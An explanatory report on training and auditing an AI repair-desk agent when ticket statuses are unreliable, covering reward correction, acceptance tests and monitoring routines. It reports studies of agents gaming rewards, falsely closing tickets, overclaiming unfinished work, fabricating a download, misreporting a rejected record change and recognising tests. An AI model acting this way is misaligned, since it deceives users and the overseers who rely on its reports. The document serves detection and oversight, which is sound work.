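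A large model can memorize its training data. The forward-corrected penalty for a single ticket is smallest when the model gives a 100% chance of a real repair if the ticket is marked "resolved", and a 0% chance if it is marked "unresolved". A model that has memorized every ticket therefore reproduces the recorded statuses, with or without the correction. Stopping training early helps, according to *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (2026). The developer should choose when to stop by testing the model on the trusted set, not on held-out records.

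A simpler method leaves the training unchanged. The developer trains the model on the recorded statuses, then applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to each prediction. The formula changes a prediction of 51% to 20%. Any prediction below 38.7% becomes negative, so the developer has to set it to zero.

All these methods, as the desk would use them, assume the same error rates for every kind of ticket. For a top-up on a slow leak, the model predicts a 90% chance of "resolved", which the simple method converts to 86%, but the true chance is 5%. The developer would need a separate sample of slow leaks to estimate their error rates.

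### Correct the reward

The same arithmetic can correct the reward in reinforcement learning. Let the record be 1 for "resolved" and 0 for "unresolved". Among faults that nobody fixed, its average is the false positive rate. Among fixed faults, its average is one minus the false negative rate, which equals the false positive rate plus J. Subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by J therefore gives averages of 0 and 1:

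corrected reward = (record − false positive rate) ÷ J.

At the repair desk, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.387) ÷ 0.598, or +1.02, for a fault marked "resolved" and (0 − 0.387) ÷ 0.598, or −0.65, for one marked "unresolved". Of the faults that were really fixed, 98.6% are marked "resolved" and 1.4% "unresolved", so their average reward is 1. Of the unfixed faults, 38.7% are marked "resolved" and 61.3% "unresolved", so their average reward is 0.

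After the correction, a genuine attempt with a 70% chance of success has an average reward of 0.70, which is the correct value. But an agent that closes every ticket without a repair receives 1.02 each time. The correction therefore increases the false closure's lead from 0.19 (1.00 against 0.81 with the raw status) to 0.32.

This happens because the correction only shifts and stretches the reward, so an action that earns more than another on average before the correction still earns more afterwards. The developer also can't fix the problem by measuring separate error rates for closures without a repair. All of them are marked "resolved", so their false positive rate is 100%, J is zero and the formula divides by zero. The only remedy is to find out whether anybody repaired the boiler.

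The correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, which subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. In the earlier group of eight attempts, the five that ended in "resolved" each had an advantage of 0.77, and they have the same advantage with the corrected rewards of 1.02 and −0.65. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, therefore divide by an estimate of how much the true rewards vary. They also tested a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. In that variant, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1 ÷ J, or 1.67 at the repair desk, which restores the strength of the signal that the errors had weakened.

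In their experiments, a small Llama model trained with an error-prone reward model solved 59.2% of school mathematics problems with the correction and 52.5% without it. The other gains with this variant ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 points in mathematics and from 0.1 to 1.5 points in programming.

The results for ordinary GRPO are harder to interpret. With one reward model, accuracy was 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with the simple correction and 79.1% with the adjusted version. El Mansouri and colleagues' own mathematics implies that the simple correction changes nothing, so the 3.7-point drop is probably chance, though they take it as evidence that the simple correction is not enough. The adjusted version's gain over no correction is smaller than that drop, so it may be chance too.

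Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, used the corrected reward to train agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. A model looked at the final screenshot and judged whether the agent had finished the task. They set aside a third of their own tasks to measure the judge's errors on each operating system. When they trained a separate agent for each system, the correction raised success rates by an average of 5.1 points compared with training on the judge's raw verdicts.

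The smallest of those gains, 1.4 points, was on Linux, where the judge missed about half the successes and accepted a quarter of the failures, so its J was only about 0.23. Sumyk and Kosovan note that shifting and stretching the reward should not change the direction of training on average, so the gains may come partly from the rewards' new scale. They also warn that the judge's error rates may change as the agent improves.

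The correction can change the agent's choices when error rates differ between its options. Both teams fix 69% of faults, but with the raw status as the reward, sending a job to the south team gives an average reward of 0.89, compared with 0.71 for the north team. With a separate correction for each team, a "resolved" ticket from the south team has a reward of 1.04 and an "unresolved" one −2.12, while the north team's rewards are 1.02 and −0.11. Both teams then average 0.69, so the agent no longer gains by choosing the less truthful team.

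Separate corrections need more checking. El Mansouri and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient sample:

cases of each true outcome = 2 ÷ (*d*² × J²) × ln(4 ÷ *h*),

where *d* is the acceptable relative error in J and *h* is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. To get within 20% of the true J with 95% confidence, the desk would need about 610 fixed and 610 unfixed faults. If J were 0.10, it would need about 22,000 of each. The formula is cautious, and ordinary confidence intervals usually suggest smaller samples, but both show how quickly the cost grows as J approaches zero.

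The developer also has to keep measuring during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that sent about 10% of rejected answers to a second checker and used the results to update the correction. The trained model scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. Most of the errors in that study were correct answers in an unexpected format. At the desk, the updates would have to come from calls about the agent's own "resolved" tickets. No correction of this type in the survey, including this one, has a published test against false positives that an agent can trigger. Zhu and Kang found that a correction with the true error rate did not help when the errors were tied to particular questions.

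A developer can check before training whether a reward favours the wrong action. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, did this with models that explain why a security program allowed or blocked an action. They could calculate exactly which facts had determined each decision. They then measured how often an imperfect scoring rule gave the higher score to the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half, and whether its scores were too high or too low on average.

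One rule gave credit whenever the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, even if the explanation also listed irrelevant ones. It ranked the worse explanation higher 21% of the time. During training, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant facts. The rule's score ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on exact scores raised the true score to 0.87. Random errors only weakened learning, even when they produced more wrong rankings than this rule did. The damage varied between replications, so the test predicts the kind of failure better than its severity.

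On the technicians' tickets, the desk's status ranks an unfixed fault above a fixed one 20% of the time by this measure. For unfixed faults that the agent closed without a repair, the figure is 51%, no better than chance. The corrected reward gives the same two figures.

### Leave the field out

A field should be removed from the training data if its J is close to zero, or if nobody can measure J and there is reason to distrust the people who filled it in. The rest of the ticket may still be useful. An agent can learn which questions to ask from the tenants' messages, and which valve fits which boiler from the parts orders, without learning to write "resolved".

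The drawback is that the agent gets no information about which repairs work. The developer has to supply that information from the trusted set or a simulation, or limit the agent to tasks that do not depend on it, such as booking visits. For imitation learning, the developer can replace "resolved" with what the technician observed, such as "pressure 1.4 bar after twenty minutes", if the ticket contains a genuine reading.

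The usual mistake is to remove the status column but leave the same claim in other fields. A note that ends "all fixed" or an automatic email thanking the tenant for their patience can reveal the status, so the developer should check whether a simple model can still predict the removed column from the remaining fields.

### Choosing a method

The developer can judge the type of error by comparing error rates between teams, faults and periods in the validation sample. If the rates differ by more than chance, the errors depend on the case. To identify errors the agent can trigger, the developer can check whether the agent can write to the field or affect the person who does. The middle column assumes at least three sources whose errors are independent of one another.

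| Type of error | Reference standard for a random sample | Several imperfect sources | Only the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Convert predictions with the measured error rate, and collect more tickets | Estimate the error rate from the sources, then do the same | Use the model for rankings and for decisions with a 50% cut-off |
| Dependent on the true outcome | Convert predictions, or use forward correction and stop training early | Estimate both error rates from the sources, then do the same | Use the model only for rankings |
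| Dependent on the particular case | Measure each group separately, relabel the worst groups, and use prediction-powered inference for averages | Replace the record with the most reliable source | Leave the field out |
| Errors the agent can trigger | Base the reward on checked outcomes, with enough checks to make false closures unprofitable | Base the reward on a source the agent cannot influence | Do not use the record as a reward |

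## Testing the agent and auditing the records it writes

After correcting the data, the labels or the reward, a developer still doesn't know whether the agent gets boilers repaired. The developer can't tell from the agent's tickets, because an agent that has learned to close tickets falsely will produce tickets that look excellent. The desk has to give the agent some real jobs and check what happened to the boilers.

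### An acceptance test

Suppose the repair desk runs a trial in which software assigns each new ticket at random to the agent or to the staff who normally handle it, because a manager choosing by hand would probably give the agent the easy jobs. Two weeks after each job, callers who don't know who handled it ask the tenant what the gauge reads. Every ticket assigned to the agent counts toward its score, including those it hands back to a person, so it can't raise its score by declining difficult work.

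The desk has few working hours to meet its 48-hour promise when a fault is reported on a Friday. The invented results below therefore show Friday tickets separately. They make up a fifth of the total.

| Fault reported | Staff: recorded as resolved | Staff: boiler works | Agent: recorded as resolved | Agent: boiler works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | 79% | 70% | 86% | 75% |
| Friday | 84% | 65% | 96% | 50% |
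| All tickets | 80% | 69% | 88% | 70% |

The agent's recorded success rate is eight points higher than the staff's overall and 12 points higher on Fridays. Its verified success rate is one point higher overall but 15 points lower on Fridays. Of every 100 Friday tickets it handled, the agent marked 96 "resolved" but only 50 boilers work, so at least 46 are false closures. A manager might accept the agent after seeing only the bottom row, and certainly would after seeing only the recorded columns.

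The desk should produce the same table for each team and each site, including a site whose old tickets the agent never trained on. It should sort tickets by something settled before the agent starts, such as the day of the report, rather than by how close a job came to its deadline, which the agent can change by booking visits earlier or later.

The callers need about 170 Friday tickets from the agent and 170 from the staff to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gap on Fridays. A simple random sample of 600 tickets would contain only about 120 Friday tickets in all, so the desk should check a larger share of the Friday tickets. The one-point overall lead means very little, because confirming a difference that small would take about 33,000 calls for each group.

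### What agreement with a log measures

Calling tenants is slow, so a developer may be tempted to test the agent against old logs instead. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) did this in *The Stochastic Gap* with a multinational company's purchasing log, which contains 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million steps, such as recording the arrival of goods or removing a block on a payment.

A simple simulated agent was built from the earliest 80% of the cases and tested on the rest. In each situation, the agent chose whichever step had most often come next in the earlier cases. It passed the decision to a person if the situation was rare, hard to predict or involved a lot of money. A choice counted as correct if it matched the next step in the log.

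At one setting, the agent's own choices matched the log 63.7% of the time, close to the 67.5% predicted from earlier cases. It passed an average of 2.26 decisions per case to a person. Only 16.1% of cases went through without help or a mismatch, because a case has several steps and either can happen at each one.

These figures are useful for planning because they show how predictable the work is, roughly how much human attention an agent would need, and where the records contain few examples. When Pal and Bhattacharya described each situation in detail, 12.5% of the logged steps belonged to combinations of situation and action with fewer than 1,000 examples. A developer could give jobs involving these rarer combinations extra weight in a real trial.

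But agreement with the log does not measure whether the logged step was right. If an employee wrongly removed a payment block, an agent that leaves the block in place loses a point. The log also can't show what would have followed a different choice, so after a mismatch the test moves on to the next logged step and the agent never sees the results of its own choice. Pal and Bhattacharya describe their test as a form of imitation and say it cannot replace an evaluation of a deployed system.

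At the repair desk, a test of this kind could pick the wrong agent. In the hour before a deadline, when 60% of the technicians' closures were false, an agent that always closes without a repair would match them 60% of the time, compared with 40% for an agent that never does so.

### How many closures to check

Before the desk lets the agent close tickets on its own, it might require that fewer than 2% of the agent's closures be false. If exactly 2% were false, the chance that *n* randomly picked closures would all be true is 0.98 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% when *n* reaches 149. Checking about 150 random closures and finding none false therefore supports a rate below 2% at 95% confidence. For other sample sizes with no false closures, dividing 3 by the number checked gives the approximate upper limit on the rate at the same confidence.

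If the callers find one false closure, they need 236 checked closures to support the same claim, and if they find two, 313. The desk has to choose one of these plans before the first call, because extending the sample whenever the result is disappointing gives a bad agent several chances to pass.

Good agents also often fail a small test. An agent whose true rate of false closures is 1% would get through 149 checks without one only 22% of the time. It would pass the 313-check version, which allows two failures, 39% of the time. A developer who expects a rate near 1% should plan for an even larger sample.

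The result applies only to the group of tickets that was sampled. If the desk wants the 2% guarantee for each of its two teams, separately for Fridays and other days, it must sample 150 closures from each of the four groups. That is 600 calls, or about a month of one person's work. If tenants' answers reveal only three in four false closures, because slow leaks take longer to show, 150 calls that find none support a rate below 2.7% rather than 2%.

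An agent that never closed a ticket would also have no false closures, so the desk needs both this test and the comparison of verified success rates.

### Reports of work the agent did not do

Once it is in use, the agent also writes records, setting statuses, adding notes and telling tenants what it has done. Researchers have measured how often such reports are false, mostly in software and simulated offices, where they can compare every claim with a log of the agent's actions.

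In September 2026, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduced OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security problems. The researchers gave 12 models neutral instructions and ensured that all the files fit within the amount of text each model can handle at once. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. By that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 attempts.

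An agent that skips a file overclaims only if it doesn't admit the gap. Agents admitted the gap in 19.6% of incomplete reviews, did not mention it in 27.5%, and claimed to have reviewed everything in 52.8%. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user, through a false claim or silence, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more (76.8%), but their users knew that somebody had to look again.

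These rates should not be applied to ordinary office work. The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. More generally, every model's reports were unreliable when the work was incomplete. Newer models still have this problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported in November 2026 that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

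The OverclaimBench paper suggests that training rewards the appearance of finished work, much as using ticket status as the reward would, but it does not test this. OpenAI had earlier given a model impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave agents tasks that were impossible to complete. In one group of tasks, the researchers disabled the file-reading tool and asked 11 models a question about a file's contents. GPT-4.1 answered without reporting the problem in 27.5% of cases and Kimi-k2 in 97.5%. When a download failed, some models wrote a file themselves and presented it as the download.

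Changing the instructions reduced this only slightly. Strict answer formats made it more common, and a ticket form with a compulsory status menu is one such format. The menu should at least include "could not complete".

### False success in customer service

The evidence closest to a repair desk comes from simulated customer service. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 conversations in which agents from eight model families handled requests such as a flight change or a refund. A database showed whether the agent had made the change. Agents failed in 1,730 conversations. In 616 of these (36%), the agent claimed success in its last message, and in 753 it admitted failure or handed over to a person. The rest were ambiguous.

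That 36% is a false positive rate, close to the 38.7% for the desk's technicians, and not the share of the agents' success claims that were false. If every successful agent also reported its success, that share was about 7%, because the agents succeeded far more often than they failed.

The rate was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result. An agent may make fewer false claims when the customer can check, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecom was the only one of the three settings that worked that way, and it produced just 15 false claims. The desk could easily try this by asking the tenant to read out the gauge before the agent closes the ticket.

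Advani also examined agents that set a status field themselves, as the desk's agent does. In 1,879 failed attempts at tasks in apps for shopping, payments and music, the agents wrote "success" 75.8% of the time. Two other agent designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome, so Youden's index was zero and the field was useless. The models in this part of the study are old, so the 75.8% is a poor guide to current ones, but a status field that always reads "success" would be just as uninformative with a better model.

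Many companies would have another language model read the conversations and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five such judges with several sets of instructions. None scored above 0.65 in customer service, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, apparently because they treated confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word counts did much better. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier caught 72% of the false claims and the best judge caught 13%.

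About half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Current models may also be better judges than the ones in the study, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The desk can use either tool to help decide whom to call first, but not to confirm that a boiler works.

### Refused changes and a ticket that was right

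*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, October 2026) tested 19 current models in simulated companies. The agents worked with copies of real business products, including Slack and the support system Zendesk. A gateway blocked every change the agents attempted and, in most tasks, told them nothing had changed.

Each model tried 41 tasks three times. Of 2,304 attempts that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation, such as revealing a confidential score. The most common violation, found in 290 attempts, was a false claim about an action or a record. Every model made at least one such claim. In one task, the user asked the agent to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic. The gateway rejected the correction, but in 10 of 57 attempts the agent told the clinic that the record was up to date.

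To catch that, an auditor has to compare the agent's messages with the log of what its actions returned. An audit of the database alone would not be enough, because the allergy record still held its old value, consistent with the gateway's log, and the only false statement was in a message to the clinic.

Sadon and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt the agents, so the 40% violation rate does not describe everyday work. That rate may also leave out some violations, because a person read only the attempts that software had flagged. The results are still useful for comparing models. Nova Pro had one of the four lowest violation rates, at 23%, but it did the job correctly in only 30 of 122 answered attempts. GPT-6 Astra had a similar violation rate and did the job correctly in 88 of 123.

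Results in one kind of work were also a poor guide to results in another. GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 attempts at refunds and orders but 12 in 36 attempts involving confidential fields or misleading documents. Claude Opus 5.5 had 12 violations in the 18 refund and order attempts and 3 in the other 36. An agent that passes its test on boiler tickets should therefore take a separate test on invoices before it handles them.

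In another task, the ticket was accurate, but most agents trusted false Slack messages instead. The user asked for the current status of a Zendesk ticket and told the agent to check two Slack channels first for updates. Zendesk showed the ticket as solved, and its history showed no reopening, but the researchers had planted messages in both channels saying that someone had reopened it. Sixteen of the 19 models reported the ticket as open, in 47 of 57 attempts. In one of its attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 checked the ticket's history and noted that it contradicted the messages.

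This task shows why it would be a mistake to teach an agent to distrust every status, as a developer might after months of finding false closures. The user asked about the ticket's status, which the company keeps in Zendesk. If the user had asked whether the customer's problem was fixed, a message saying that it had come back would have been evidence. Sadon and colleagues recommend that the agent follow the record the company relies on and tell the user about the conflict.

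How far an agent should trust a record depends on what other information it has. At the repair desk, a "resolved" status is right 85% of the time. That rises to about 92% if nobody calls again from the same address within two weeks, and falls to 25% if somebody does. An agent given these figures can accept most closures and question those followed by another call.

### Errors that return through memory

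Some agents store their past work and consult it on later jobs. Suppose the repair agent tops up a leaking boiler, closes the ticket and records the job as a success. After several such jobs, it writes a rule that top-ups cure pressure loss. It follows the rule on the next leak, closes that ticket too, and stores another apparent success that supports the rule. If a supervisor deletes only the rule, the agent may derive it again from the stored jobs.

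Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. They tested agents on simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science over ten rounds of practice. In one comparison, both versions of an agent could write guidance for a task from earlier attempts. One stored the guidance for later use, and the other discarded it and kept only the attempts and their outcomes.

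Discarding the guidance gave better results in all four settings. With the model Llama-4-Scout, success on new household tasks was 54.7% without stored guidance and 26.7% with it. The difference was smallest for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which succeeded on 96.0% of the same tasks without the guidance and 92.7% with it.

This is good evidence that keeping guidance can do harm, but weaker evidence that errors lead to more errors. Wang and colleagues flagged rules whose use was associated with lower success. In most of the six settings, a new rule was more likely to be flagged if it came from attempts in which the agent had seen a flagged rule. The largest difference in flagging rates was 55 percentage points. They call this an association because difficult tasks might explain both the bad rules and the poor results.

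*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) made a more direct comparison using a driving agent. The agent drove worse when it stored its own imperfect routes than when researchers replaced them with the correct ones, whichever method it used to decide what to store.

Unlike the repair agent, Wang and colleagues' agents also learned from the simulation whether each attempt had really succeeded. A repair agent that sees only the ticket's status would store its false closures as successes, so its bad rules would look better supported than those agents' bad rules did.

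### Agent-written records in the next training set

Even an agent without a memory can pass its errors on to later agents. Its closures go into the same database as the technicians', often under the same codes, and a developer may later train a new agent on them. The new records then seem to confirm the old ones, as when police patrols produce the crime data used to direct later patrols.

Suppose each new agent falsely closes the same share of tickets as in its training data, plus 5% of the tickets it would otherwise have closed correctly. If each agent trains only on tickets the previous agent marked "resolved", the share of false closures rises from 15% to 19%, then 23%, then 27%, and reaches about half after ten rounds. If technicians still write half of the training tickets and 15% of theirs are false closures, the share in the training set levels off at about 19%.

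The 5% is invented, and a real agent might add more errors or fewer. But the calculation shows why the desk should keep sending some tickets to its staff. Those tickets slow the growth of errors and let the desk keep comparing the agent's verified success rate with its staff's.

The agent's records also need their own validation sample, because an agent that never closes the wrong ticket by accident may still close every ticket that nears its deadline, whether or not the problem is fixed.

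### A monitoring routine

The desk should start by marking every record with its author. Labels such as "Agent, version 3", "technician" and "closed automatically after 14 days" would distinguish different kinds of closure. If a technician approves a closure that the agent proposed, the ticket should list both. The developer can then keep the agent's unchecked closures out of its memory and the next training set.

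Each closure also needs evidence from a source the agent can't write to, such as the van's location, the warehouse log or the technician's photograph of the gauge. Software can then reject a closure if nobody visited the address. Sadon and colleagues advise companies to log the result of every action outside the model and to check the system whenever an agent reports a change. Evidence of a visit does not prove that the technician fixed the fault, especially if it is a slow leak.

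Random audits can check for what the evidence misses. The desk should draw the sample after the tickets are closed, on a system the agent can't read, because an agent that could recognize a test in advance might work carefully only then. This is a practical concern with current models. According to the AI news publication Transformer, the evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra recognized its tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour in them were weak evidence about its alignment. If the audit is a call to the tenant two weeks after an ordinary job, the agent sees no sign of a test while it works.

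For earlier warnings, the desk could train a word-based classifier like Advani's on its own examples to flag suspicious conversations. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) instead read a model's internal activity while it worked, and prompted it to re-examine its evidence when the risk of a false report seemed high. This cut overstated reports by 40.6% on average. The method worked on three small open models, but a company that rents a closed model usually can't see the internal activity it requires. Both methods should supplement the random audits, because neither shows how many false reports it missed.

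Managers should write the rules for stopping the agent before it starts, when nobody yet depends on it. Suppose callers check 50 random closures a week, which takes about 12 hours, and the rule is to stop the agent if four or more are false. If the true rate of false closures stays at 2%, the agent will be stopped needlessly about once a year. If the rate jumps to 10%, there is a 75% chance of triggering the rule with one week's sample and a 94% chance with two weeks' samples. The calls come two weeks after each job, so the desk will find out about three weeks after the trouble begins.

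| What the desk finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Four or more false closures in a week's 50 | Withdraws the agent's permission to close tickets, and rechecks closures made since the last week that passed |
| Altered or invented evidence on any ticket | Stops the agent at once and preserves its logs |
| Recorded success rising for a month while verified success does not | Checks 150 more closures from each team |
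| A new model version, bonus, deadline or status code | Repeats the acceptance test |

An agent that loses permission to close tickets can still book visits and order parts while a person sets each ticket's status. Whoever decides whether to withdraw that permission should not have a bonus that depends on how many tickets the desk closes.
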